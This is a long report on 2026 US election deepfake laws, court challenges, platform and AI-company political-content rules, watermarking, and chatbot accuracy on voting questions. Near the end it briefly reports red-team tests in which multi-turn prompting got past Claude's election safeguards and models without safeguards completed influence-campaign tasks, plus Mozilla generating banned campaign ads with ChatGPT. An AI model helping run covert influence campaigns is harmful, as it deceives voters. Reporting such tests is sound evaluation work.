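A law that covers only a short period before an election is easier to defend in court, because it restricts speech only when a correction is least likely to reach voters in time. But a campaign can release a deepfake a week before the period begins and let other people keep sharing it.

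Most laws exempt satire and parody, and many exempt news coverage. Oregon's also exempts online platforms and broadcasters that are paid to air an ad. The broadcaster exemption is sensible, because a station could otherwise face a state penalty for airing a candidate's deepfake ad that it had no right to refuse. Oregon's law also doesn't cover impressions of a candidate done without technology.

In most states, a person shown in a deepfake can sue the sponsor to have it removed. California lets anyone sue. In Maryland, only the state can enforce the law. Any Oregon voter can file a complaint, but only state officials can take the case to court. Officials are less likely than candidates to go to court over an ad that is merely unkind, but they can be slow to act.

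### Christopher Kohls and the two California laws

Christopher Kohls makes political parodies under the name "Mr Reagan". On July 26, 2024, he posted a mock campaign video that used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to make her appear to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. Elon Musk then shared it on X, which he owns, without mentioning that it was a parody or that AI had made the voice.

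California Governor Gavin Newsom condemned the video, and on September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of materially deceptive election messages. AB 2655 required large platforms to deal with such messages when users reported them close to an election. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also challenged the laws.

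Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, blocked AB 2839 two weeks after Kohls sued, and on August 29, 2025 ruled that the whole law was unconstitutional. He found that it discriminated between viewpoints because, for example, it covered fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. He applied strict scrutiny, and the law failed because it restricted far more speech than protecting elections required. In his view, the state had gone straight to censorship when it could have relied on fact-checks and replies.

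California argued that AB 2839 only required a label on satire. Judge Mendez answered that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke". Kohls's lawyers say the required text was too big to fit on his videos. Mendez also objected that the law let people sue over videos that hadn't injured them, and that it was too vague. California couldn't tell the court whether the Harris video was illegal, so parodists couldn't be expected to know either.

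An exemption for satire wouldn't have fixed everything Mendez found wrong with California's AB 2839, although Wiley's summary attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to the lack of one. The missing exemption was a large part of the California case, but a state that copied the law and added parody to its exceptions would still have to justify the breadth of the ban, the vague idea of electoral harm and the right of strangers to sue.

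Mendez had struck down AB 2655, the platform law, earlier the same month for a different reason, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The decision suggests that states can't make platforms police deepfakes unless Congress changes the law. It doesn't help a campaign or super PAC that makes a deepfake, because Section 230 doesn't protect people from liability for their own posts.

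California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. In January 2026, its attorney general asked the court to reinstate the platform law, AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. X and the other challengers responded in March. They argue that the law also violates the First Amendment, so they could win even if the appeals court disagreed with Mendez about Section 230. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet. The briefs concern AB 2655, and it isn't clear that the state is still defending AB 2839.

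California still has a third law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose when an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. In August 2026, state lawmakers were trying again to regulate AI campaign material after an ad showed Newsom using a robotic machine to pick the next governor (The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026)).

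### Minnesota's criminal ban

Minnesota's ban dates from 2023, and Kohls challenged it ten days after he sued California. This time he had a co-plaintiff, Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had voted for the ban and had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video.

The courts have so far ruled on who can sue and how soon they must do so, but not on the free speech question. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law, and on February 9, 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld her decision. The appeals court held that Kohls couldn't sue because his videos carried a parody label. A viewer who sees the label can't reasonably take the words as Harris's own, so the video isn't a deepfake under Minnesota's definition. Franson could sue because she had shared the video without the label, and there was evidence that a governor and a US senator had found it realistic. But she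 had waited more than 16 months after the law passed, which the court considered too long for someone seeking emergency protection.

The ruling considerably narrows Minnesota's ban. A video labelled as parody now falls outside it, at least in courts that follow this reading, even though the statute has no exception for parody. In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appeared in the video's title, not in the video itself, and that only the video's realism matters under the statute. If that is right, a prosecutor could still charge someone over a video labelled as parody. The court refused to rehear the case.

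A person who shares a video can lose the protection its maker had. Kohls did nothing illegal on the court's reading, but Franson arguably did, because Musk's post had dropped the label and she didn't restore it. The ban is therefore riskier for ordinary users who repost videos than for careful satirists, although prosecutors would have to prove that the user knew or should have known the video was fake.

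X filed its own suit in 2025. Provinzino put its constitutional claims on hold while Kohls's appeal was pending, and in December 2025 ruled that X couldn't pursue its Section 230 claim. Minnesota's ban applies to people who spread deepfakes to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X's lawyer had conceded that the company had no such aim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its complaint, and the state has asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

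The ban therefore remains in force, and no court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute report in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) that their case is on hold while the courts consider coordinating it with X's. The Eighth Circuit pointed out that the case might already have been nearly over if the plaintiffs hadn't appealed and then agreed to pause it.

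### The free-speech case against bans, and the reply

Challengers argue that strict scrutiny applies because a deepfake ban restricts political speech based on its content. They think less restrictive responses would nearly always be enough, since the candidate can deny the video, journalists can expose it, and the candidate can sue for defamation if it does real damage. In the Minnesota case, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) also argued that the law's terms are vague and cover parody and criticism that the First Amendment has always protected. The institute relied on *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), in which the Eighth Circuit struck down Minnesota's ban on knowingly false statements about ballot questions. That precedent is unfavorable to the state because the same court would hear any appeal over the deepfake ban.

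Minnesota's penalties add to the worry, because a state or local candidate who breaks the law must give up the nomination or office and can never be appointed to another one. Franson's lawyers argue that this could only subvert the will of the voters. They have a point about the incentives, since a prosecutor from one party could undo an election the other party won.

Defenders of bans answer that a deepfake is forged evidence, not an ordinary false claim, and that it uses a real person's face and voice without permission. Minnesota's law still lets people criticize candidates, because it allows any accusation made in words, in a cartoon or with the candidate's consent. Defenders also doubt that a denial can repair the damage, and the experiments on warnings give some support to that doubt.

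The state tried to prove this point with declarations from two experts, who both concluded that free speech alone can't counteract AI deepfakes. One of them, Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT while preparing his declaration, which cited an article that doesn't exist. Provinzino threw the declaration out. Hancock's conclusion may still be right, but the state lost some of its evidence on the question that matters most under strict scrutiny.

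Much of the dispute depends on whether labels stop people from being misled. If they do, a state can require them and doesn't need a ban. If they mostly fail, the case for a ban is stronger, but then the label laws in 28 states do little good. Judge Mendez thought a compulsory label could also violate the First Amendment if it is too large or spoils a joke. A law requiring a small label on a realistic, non-satirical fake has a much better chance in court.

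The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers the Texas and Minnesota bans "on shaky legal ground" after the California ruling. Maryland's may be vulnerable too. It is narrower than AB 2839 because it requires a guilty state of mind and some harm, but it doesn't define the harm, and Mendez faulted California's law for that kind of vagueness. His decision doesn't bind judges in Maryland or Minnesota, though they may find it persuasive.

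### Jonathan Lockwood's videos and the Oregon label law

Oregon's label law passed in 2024 with broad support from both parties, and nobody tested it until 2026. Jonathan Lockwood, a former legislative aide seeking the Republican nomination in the 5th Congressional District, posted a series of unlabeled AI videos on Facebook. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes one in which Janelle Bynum, the Democrat who represents the district, and Governor Tina Kotek terrify children beside a statue of a winged goat with blood pouring from its mouth. The video had more than 300,000 views by early July.

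Mary Doyle, a Democrat running in a different district, complained to the state on May 15. Lockwood lost the primary that month to Patti Adair, who got 60% of the vote. In July the Secretary of State's office confirmed that it was investigating. It told Axios in August that the investigation was still open, and the state doesn't appear to have announced a result since. Even a quick decision against Lockwood would have come too late to affect the primary.

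Another of his videos shows Bynum, who used to run McDonald's restaurants, in a McDonald's uniform. She hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room and says, "Don't let me down." The video seems to meet several parts of the law easily. It opposes a clearly identified candidate, uses AI-generated images and has no disclosure. Oregon's law applies however little a campaign spends, so a free Facebook post counts. The law also has no pre-election period, so Lockwood could not argue that he posted the video outside it.

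The video may not count as "realistic but false". The uniform is exaggerated, the doors swing unnaturally on their hinges, and VanderHart found it hard to imagine that anyone would think the scene took place. The state could respond that the law refers to a depiction that a reasonable person would believe "is of a real individual", which might mean only that viewers recognise Bynum, not that they believe the locker room scene happened. But this reading would require a label on nearly every lifelike caricature of a politician, so a judge would probably avoid it.

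Lockwood could also argue that the law doesn't apply to a scene AI invented entirely, because there is no original version that left a different impression. He could also rely on the exemption for satire and parody, which he raised in his reply to the state. A congresswoman in an oversized fast-food uniform looks like satire, even if it is crude. On these facts the state would probably lose and have to pay Lockwood's legal fees, because Oregon courts must award them to whichever side wins. Officials therefore have a good reason to be cautious about taking him to court.

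A decision in Colorado supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator, filed a complaint about a 45-second video from the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed a tax measure she had sponsored. The video showed her as a grocery cashier who refuses to give a customer change. Its disclosure notice was small, lasted about three seconds and contained a joke about never getting a human cashier, according to Wilson's *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law* (2026). In November a state hearing officer dismissed the complaint because the video was parody and satire, and Kipp can't file it again, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). Two other complaints were still waiting for review.

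A more promising test case arose in Oregon two weeks before the midterms. Don't Rank Julia, a political action committee opposing Multnomah County chair candidate Julia Brim-Edwards, posted a photo of her looking grey, grim and, according to the person who complained, 15 to 20 years older than she is. The picture closely resembled a frame from a 2023 television interview. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) found metadata in the file indicating it was "made with Google AI".

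In this case, the original photo is available for comparison, and the edited image is realistic and clearly not a joke. A donor to the committee relayed the designer's explanation that the photo was "edited in Photoshop, not AI". This may not help the committee, because the Oregon law also covers "similar digital technology". The committee could still argue that a harsher complexion and a frown don't create a materially different impression of a candidate. Campaigns have long printed unflattering photos of their opponents. The committee removed the picture from its website after OPB asked about it, but left it on Instagram, at least at first.

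Oregon is also investigating whether Brooke West, a candidate for county commission, used AI images in her own campaign material without a notice. The law covers messages that support a candidate as well as attacks.

### Why Texas had so little to apply

Texas was one of the first states to ban election deepfakes, but its 2019 law did not stop the videos of James Talarico. The law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. It defines a deepfake video as one made to deceive that appears to show a real person doing something they didn't do.

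For the November election, the law's 30-day period began on October 4. The law didn't prohibit the Republican Senate committee from releasing its deepfake of Talarico in March, or Citizens for Sanity from posting its songs and sketches in June. Millions of people could see a video before October, and the law doesn't clearly require anyone to take down what they published earlier.

Prosecutors would have struggled with ads released in October too, because they would have had to prove that the creator meant to deceive. A defence lawyer would cite the Senate committee's faint AI notice and "dramatic reading" narration as proof that it wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and the Citizens for Sanity song was too absurd to pass for a real recording. The law also covers only video, so it never restricts cloned voices in robocalls or radio ads, and it doesn't apply to people who only share a deepfake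 someone else created.

In 2025 the Texas House passed a bill that would have required disclosures in political ads that use AI or substantially alter real images, but it stalled in the Senate. As a result, The Texas Tribune described AI in the state's political advertising as a "free-for-all".

The bill would have changed less than its supporters might hope. It would have applied most clearly to ads with no AI notice, such as John Cornyn's January 2026 video mocking his Republican rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog". Paxton's Bible ad and the Senate committee's fake of Talarico already had labels, and whether those were good enough would have depended on the bill's rules about size and timing. Under a law like Oregon's, which sets no minimum size or duration, a campaign could argue that even the faint label complied.

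### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Republicans in Washington have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban was worded broadly enough that it might have blocked election deepfake laws too. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would replace state AI laws with a single national standard.

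Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the executive order didn't change any state's rules on election deepfakes. It mainly targeted laws on companies that develop AI or use it in their products. But it also singled out laws that compel "deployers" of AI to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and a campaign that publishes an AI ad could count as a deployer. The proposed bill was supposed to exempt some state laws, including those that protect children. The exemptions didn't include election laws, though more could be added.

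So far the order doesn't seem to have discouraged states from passing election laws. Maryland and Louisiana both passed them in the following six months. Private parties, not the Justice Department, brought the California and Minnesota cases.

The department did side with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, against another Minnesota law, which restricts tools for making sexual deepfakes. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block that law in September 2026. Sexual images of private individuals don't raise the same free-speech problem as a fake of a politician, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether Minnesota's election ban will survive. But it shows that the federal government's support doesn't guarantee that a court will block a state deepfake law.

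## Rules set by platforms and AI companies

Deepfake laws apply to whoever makes or publishes an ad. In 2026 a campaign also had to follow the rules of the platform that showed its ad and of the company whose software made it. These rules can be much stricter than state laws, because the First Amendment limits governments, not private companies.

### Paid ads on four platforms

The rules for paid political ads come from Google's *Political content* (which also covers YouTube), Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections* and X's *Political Content*.

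| Platform | Political ads in the US | When the advertiser must declare AI | What the viewer sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and YouTube | Allowed for verified advertisers | When an ad contains realistic synthetic or altered content that matters to its claims | A notice in the ad | Suspension of the account, after at least 7 days' warning |
| Meta | Allowed for authorised advertisers, but no new ads in the last week | When another company's generative AI made realistic images, video or sound of invented people, words or events | Information on the ad and in Meta's public ad archive | Rejection of the ad, and possible further penalties for repeat offenders |
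| TikTok | Banned | Does not arise | Does not arise | The policy lets no such ad run |
| X | Allowed for certified US advertisers | Never, under X's own rules | Nothing | None for undeclared AI |

Google's rule is the clearest. When the advertiser ticks a box, Google adds the notice to ads that play before or during a video, including on television screens, and to ads in Shorts and feeds on phones. In other formats, the advertiser must also add a prominent notice. Cropping, colour correction and red-eye removal don't require a notice. This exemption addresses the objection FIRE raised to the FCC's plan for broadcast ads. In July 2026 Google introduced a general AI label setting for advertisers, but it told election advertisers to keep using the separate box (*Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)*, 2026).

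The rule doesn't appear to apply to candidates for local offices such as mayor or county commission, because Google's definition of a US election ad covers federal and state offices, parties and state ballot measures. In Maryland and Washington, Google doesn't accept ads about state and local elections.

Meta narrowed its disclosure rule during the campaign. Advertisers used to have to declare any realistic content that was "digitally created or altered" to show something false. The rule now covers only content made or edited with third-party generative AI tools, so a campaign that uses ordinary editing software to cut the word "not" from an opponent's speech no longer has to declare it. The rule also excludes content made with Meta's own AI tools, presumably because Meta can identify that content itself.

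In the same revision, Meta announced that from June 1, 2026 it would also use software to detect AI in ads. When the software detects AI, an "AI Info" label appears in a panel that viewers open through a three-dot menu. Many participants in the New York University experiment missed labels shown on screen, so very few voters are likely to find one behind a menu.

Meta blocks new political ads in the final week before an election because opponents may not have time to contest new claims, according to its midterm plan (Meta, 2026). But an ad that at least one person saw before then can keep running. A campaign could show a deepfake to a handful of people eight days before the election, then spend most of its money promoting it in the last week.

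TikTok bans more than campaign ads. Politicians and political organisations can't advertise anything there, and creators can't accept money to post political content. Only official election bodies may run ads about elections.

X bans false or misleading content in political ads, but all its examples concern voting, such as wrong information about how to take part. It makes advertisers solely responsible for complying with disclosure laws. X lets campaigns target people on their existing lists and users who resemble their followers. Google lets election advertisers target ads only by location, age, gender and the subject of the page or video.

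### Ordinary posts

A candidate can avoid the ad rules by posting a video without paying to promote it, as Jonathan Lockwood did on Facebook in Oregon. Meta's rule for these posts is broader than its ad rule in one way, because people must label any photorealistic video or realistic sound that was digitally created or altered, whatever the tool. They don't have to label still pictures, though Meta adds an "AI info" label to any it detects as AI-generated.

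YouTube has a similar rule for creators and uses detection software to label content they don't declare. According to Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, a candidate can use YouTube's likeness detection to search for videos in which AI seems to have copied their face. The candidate can then ask YouTube to remove a video through its privacy complaint process. This helps most in local races, where fact-checkers might never look at a fake, but the candidate has to sign up and make the request.

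TikTok's rules for Israel's October 2026 election allow realistic AI content if it is labeled. The Jerusalem Post reported that TikTok would remove even labeled fabrications if they could mislead voters or impersonate politicians. Of the four platforms' rules, this one is closest to Maryland's ban.

The *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) of X, formerly Twitter, barred deceptive fakes that were likely to cause harm and allowed the company to label or remove them. A year later, Elon Musk reposted the fake Kamala Harris video without a label. In March 2026 X introduced a disclosure rule for AI videos, but it covered only videos of armed conflicts posted by creators who earn a share of X's revenue (*X moves to flag AI war videos but the policy has holes* (2026)).

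Meta and X also rely on Community Notes, short corrections that users write. On Meta's platforms, a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other approve it. This makes it harder for one party to control the notes, but it probably also makes them slow or rare on the most divisive posts, including attacks on candidates.

### What campaigns may do with the AI tools

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took quite different approaches to campaigns in 2026.

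| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing emails, texts or ads for many voters | Banned | Allowed since September 2025, unless deceptive | Allowed, unless deceptive |
| Deciding which voter gets which message | Banned | Restricted since September 2025 | No specific rule |
| Running a chatbot that talks to voters | Banned | Not banned, but the chatbot must disclose that it is AI under the policy of November 2026 | Not banned, but nobody may pass its words off as a person's in order to deceive |
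| Imitating a real candidate | Banned without consent if it could confuse people | Banned if it misleads people | Banned without explicit disclosure if meant to deceive |

OpenAI has the strictest rules. Campaigns may use its tools for internal memos, research summaries, translation and budgets, and for drafting a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids campaign emails and texts, as well as messages tailored to particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews each tailored message before sending it. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. It also refuses to run political ads in ChatGPT.

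Many campaigns have probably broken these rules, perhaps without knowing it. Tech for Campaigns' 2023 trial of fundraising emails drafted with ChatGPT would break the rules as currently worded. Most consultants in the AAPC survey used ChatGPT, though some may write their messages to voters with another company's model. OpenAI can't easily tell whether someone who asks for an email plans to send it to one donor or to 100,000.

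OpenAI's rule also bars AI canvassing vendors like Convos from building a candidate's chatbot on OpenAI models, so they need a different supplier.

Anthropic was just as strict in 2024, when it banned campaigning and lobbying altogether, according to its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024). It dropped the blanket ban on September 15, 2025, because users had complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced it with narrower bans on deception, disruption of elections and voter targeting. A campaign could therefore use Claude to draft a leaflet in the midterms, which the 2024 ban didn't allow.

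Anthropic changed its policy again on November 12, 2026, nine days after the election, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. The *Usage Policy* now forbids automated calls or messages to voters at scale that hide their artificial origin. Its section on democratic processes doesn't mention targeting voters. The revised policy is the starting point for the 2028 elections. The rules on fake candidates matter less for Anthropic than for its rivals, since its models don't produce pictures, sound or video.

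Google has no rule specifically about campaigns. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024) bans impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes only when the aim is to deceive. The policy therefore allows a campaign to publish an openly AI-generated parody of an opponent or send a million truthful, personalised emails.

### What the AI companies have enforced

The best-known penalty for a campaign product came in January 2024, when OpenAI banned Delphi, a start-up that had used its technology to build a chatbot imitating presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC. The super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, so no company can cut off their access.

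OpenAI's main actions in 2026 concerned foreign governments. In February it reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). In June it banned two groups of accounts that probably originated in China (OpenAI, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026).

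Two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI also changed its tools to produce cartoons instead of realistic images when users ask for pictures of election interference, so that nobody can pass one off as evidence (OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026)). The change addresses fake proof of fraud, which worries election officials more than fake ads do.

Anthropic has mostly reported tests of its own models. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which would be one mistake. In longer simulated conversations, where a user tried step by step to run a covert influence campaign, the figures fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet. The second test is probably a better guide to real misuse,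 because people who want to misuse a chatbot will keep trying. The company didn't say how many real accounts it had penalised.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could run an influence campaign from start to finish on their own. The newest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on, but without them Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each completed more than half. Anthropic thought the models would still need a lot of human direction.

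In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found that Google's elections page didn't discuss what stops people from making deceptive content with its image and video generators. None of the three companies seems to have announced a penalty against an American campaign during the 2026 race. Campaigns may have followed the rules, or the companies may have missed violations or dealt with them privately.

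A campaign that dislikes one company's rules can also use another company's tools. ElevenLabs, whose software was used to make the fake Biden voice, now has election rules, as do Mistral and Snap. Musk's xAI has no clear election rules, according to Bernard.

### Provenance data and watermarks

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how the file was made or edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. When a camera or AI generator that follows the standard saves a picture, it adds a record of what made the picture and signs the record cryptographically, so that software can later detect tampering. Editing programs that follow the standard add their own entries. When someone uploads the picture, the platform can read the record and show a label.

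A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID watermark makes changes that people can't perceive but a detector can find. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in 2026, alongside C2PA records. A watermark can survive a screenshot, which discards the C2PA record, but the record can hold much more detail.

Suppose a consultant generates ten seconds of video in which an opponent insults farmers, and the generator adds both a record and a watermark. The consultant then edits the clip into a 30-second ad. If the editing program ignores the standard, the exported ad won't include the record. A supporter films the ad on a phone and posts it on a platform that doesn't look for that watermark. Voters see no label, even though the company that made the generator did everything it promised.

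The consultant could also have started with an open-source generator that adds neither mark. OpenAI has released a tool that checks whether a picture came from its own products, but Bernard notes that the company admits people can strip the signals out. A check that finds nothing doesn't show that a picture is real. Missing signals may also help explain why Gueorguieva and colleagues found no notices on the X images they checked.

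Provenance data may be more useful for genuine recordings. Google's Pixel 10 phone can attach a provenance record to photos as it takes them, and people can check the record in the Gemini app. A campaign that published crowd photos with these records could use them to rebut a rival who called the crowd AI-generated. A politician caught in a real scandal would also find it harder to benefit from the "liar's dividend" by dismissing a real photo as fake, provided that whoever took it had the right camera and kept the original.

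### What became of the Munich accord

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X. The companies promised to develop ways of tracing AI content, to look for deceptive fakes on their services and to tell the public what they were doing. The accord was voluntary and had no penalties.

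No joint agreement seems to have replaced it for the midterms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* described OpenAI's plans as building on the 2024 commitments, which some people had considered inadequate. Work on provenance has continued, and two competitors now use the same watermark.

The companies have done less well at keeping their promise to inform the public. By June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had explained how they would handle generative AI in the elections. Meta had described its labels but said nothing about safeguards on its own AI models, and Bernard found no update from Microsoft. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was still concerned despite the accord. In March he had written to technology companies to recommend measures against deceptive election content, as he had before the 2024 elections.

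### Independent checks

Outsiders have rarely tested whether companies enforce these rules, and the clearest tests are from the 2024 cycle. Shortly before that election, the watchdog Global Witness submitted ads containing election misinformation to several platforms. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok approved some of them despite its ban on political ads, and that Facebook did better than in the group's previous test. TikTok said it had wrongly approved four ads at the first stage of review and that none had run. It is unclear whether a later stage would have caught them.

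In the same election cycle, the Mozilla Foundation tested OpenAI's ban on campaign material. Using an ordinary paid ChatGPT account, it made personalised campaign ads in about five minutes.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project found that only 27% of AI ads had a label by October, but that count includes television ads, which no platform rule covers, so it doesn't measure platform compliance. Researchers could measure compliance better if Meta and Google included the AI label in their downloadable ad data. The label was missing when Brennen and colleagues built their archive, and Meta's archive has more than 18 million US entries, too many to check by eye.

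### Television and streaming

Much of the advertising money in 2026 went to television and streaming, where company rules have much less effect. A local station can't refuse a candidate's ad or add its own on-screen AI notice, and the FCC never adopted its proposal to require announcements about AI in political ads. Stations could require super PACs to label AI content in their ads, but they have no common policy on this.

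Unlike broadcasters, streaming services don't have to run candidates' ads, so each can set its own conditions. Only YouTube has a published AI rule that covers ads watched on a television. Viewers could therefore see an ad with Google's AI notice on YouTube and the same ad without it on the local news.

On broadcast television, a label normally appears only if the sponsor puts it in the ad, either by choice or because a state law requires it. State label laws therefore matter more on television than online, though some, like Louisiana's, exclude federal candidates. Unlike a platform's notice, a label inside the video stays with the ad when someone copies it.

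### Should companies decide?

The best argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that they can do things governments can't. A court would very likely strike down a law that banned realistic fakes as broadly as TikTok does. Campaigns face 31 different state laws, but a company can apply one rule nationwide and change it within days. OpenAI's switch to cartoons took effect during early voting, when no legislature could have acted. Companies can also see who is using their tools, which let OpenAI trace accounts to China.

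Companies can drop a rule just as quickly, as Meta did when it narrowed its AI disclosure requirement five months before the election. They earn money from the ads they police, and they depend on the goodwill of the politicians who buy them. Bernard points out that AI companies already face accusations of bias against conservatives, and that Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg with jail after Zuckerberg gave money for election administration in 2020. That history gives companies reasons to go easy on a president's allies. X's owner also takes part in campaigns.

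Strict rules also put small campaigns at a disadvantage. OpenAI's ban on drafting campaign emails hurts a candidate with two staff members more than one who can hire a writer, and it doesn't stop a rival from using an open-source model.

Public pressure has led social media companies to change their policies before. After years of criticism and congressional hearings, they set up ad archives and limited the personal data that political advertisers could use (CDT, 2024). Courts have so far held that federal law protects platforms from state orders to police deepfakes, so for now pressure may be the main way to influence them. OpenAI supports the federal bill to ban deceptive fakes of candidates, but Bernard observes that the bill doesn't appear to put any burden on the companies whose models make the fakes.

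## Chatbot answers about voting and help for voters

Deepfake laws and platform rules apply to what campaigns publish. But voters also ask chatbots about candidates, deadlines and polling places, and campaigns have little control over the answers.

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults taken between October 12 and 18, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). The AP-NORC figure is higher partly because it includes people who only planned to use AI.

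*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a poll of 1,892 people in May, found that 15% of registered voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 57% expected to use candidates' websites. Polls may miss some AI use, since people who read the AI-written summaries in Google's search results may not think of that as asking a chatbot.

Chatbots may be most useful in small races. David Rand, who worked on both large persuasion experiments, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had uploaded an hour-long video of a school board candidates' forum and asked an AI tool which candidate suited him best. Rand supplied the source himself, whereas most people type a question and depend on whatever the software finds.

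### The test of seven AI products

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of the answers voters get when they ask AI tools about elections. Its founder describes the results in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google Search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers, covering every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governor.

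The team took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording matched what people search for. The questions covered likely winners, policies, candidates' backgrounds, controversies and voting rules. In ten of the closest races, the team also asked about the main attacks on the Democratic candidate. It didn't ask about attacks on Republicans, so the test can't show whether chatbots handle attacks on the two parties alike.

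In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Results varied widely between products.

| Product | Voting answers that were wrong or outdated |
|---|---|
| Claude | About 33% |
| Copilot | About 25% |
| ChatGPT | About 10% |
| The other four, on average | About 7% (estimated) |
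| All seven | 13.9% |

The estimate for the other four assumes that each product answered the same number of questions. Across all subjects, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of those errors.

According to NPR's November 2026 story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

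The overall average probably overstates how often voters got a wrong answer, because it weights little-used and popular products equally. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, based on a commercial panel of chatbot users, found that 70–85% of people asking about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. For these ChatGPT users, one wrong answer in ten is a better estimate, and that is still high for a question such as when a ballot is due.

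Spanish speakers got less help. The products refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When the Spanish answers cited an official source, only 15% of those links led to a page in Spanish.

Other tests in 2026 found far higher error rates. In May, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-made voter guides. A guide makes many claims, so it has more room for error than an answer about one deadline. Because the rates depend so much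 on the questions and the marking, no single figure describes how accurate chatbots are about elections. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious mistakes of earlier models but still give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do.

### Why chatbots get voting rules wrong

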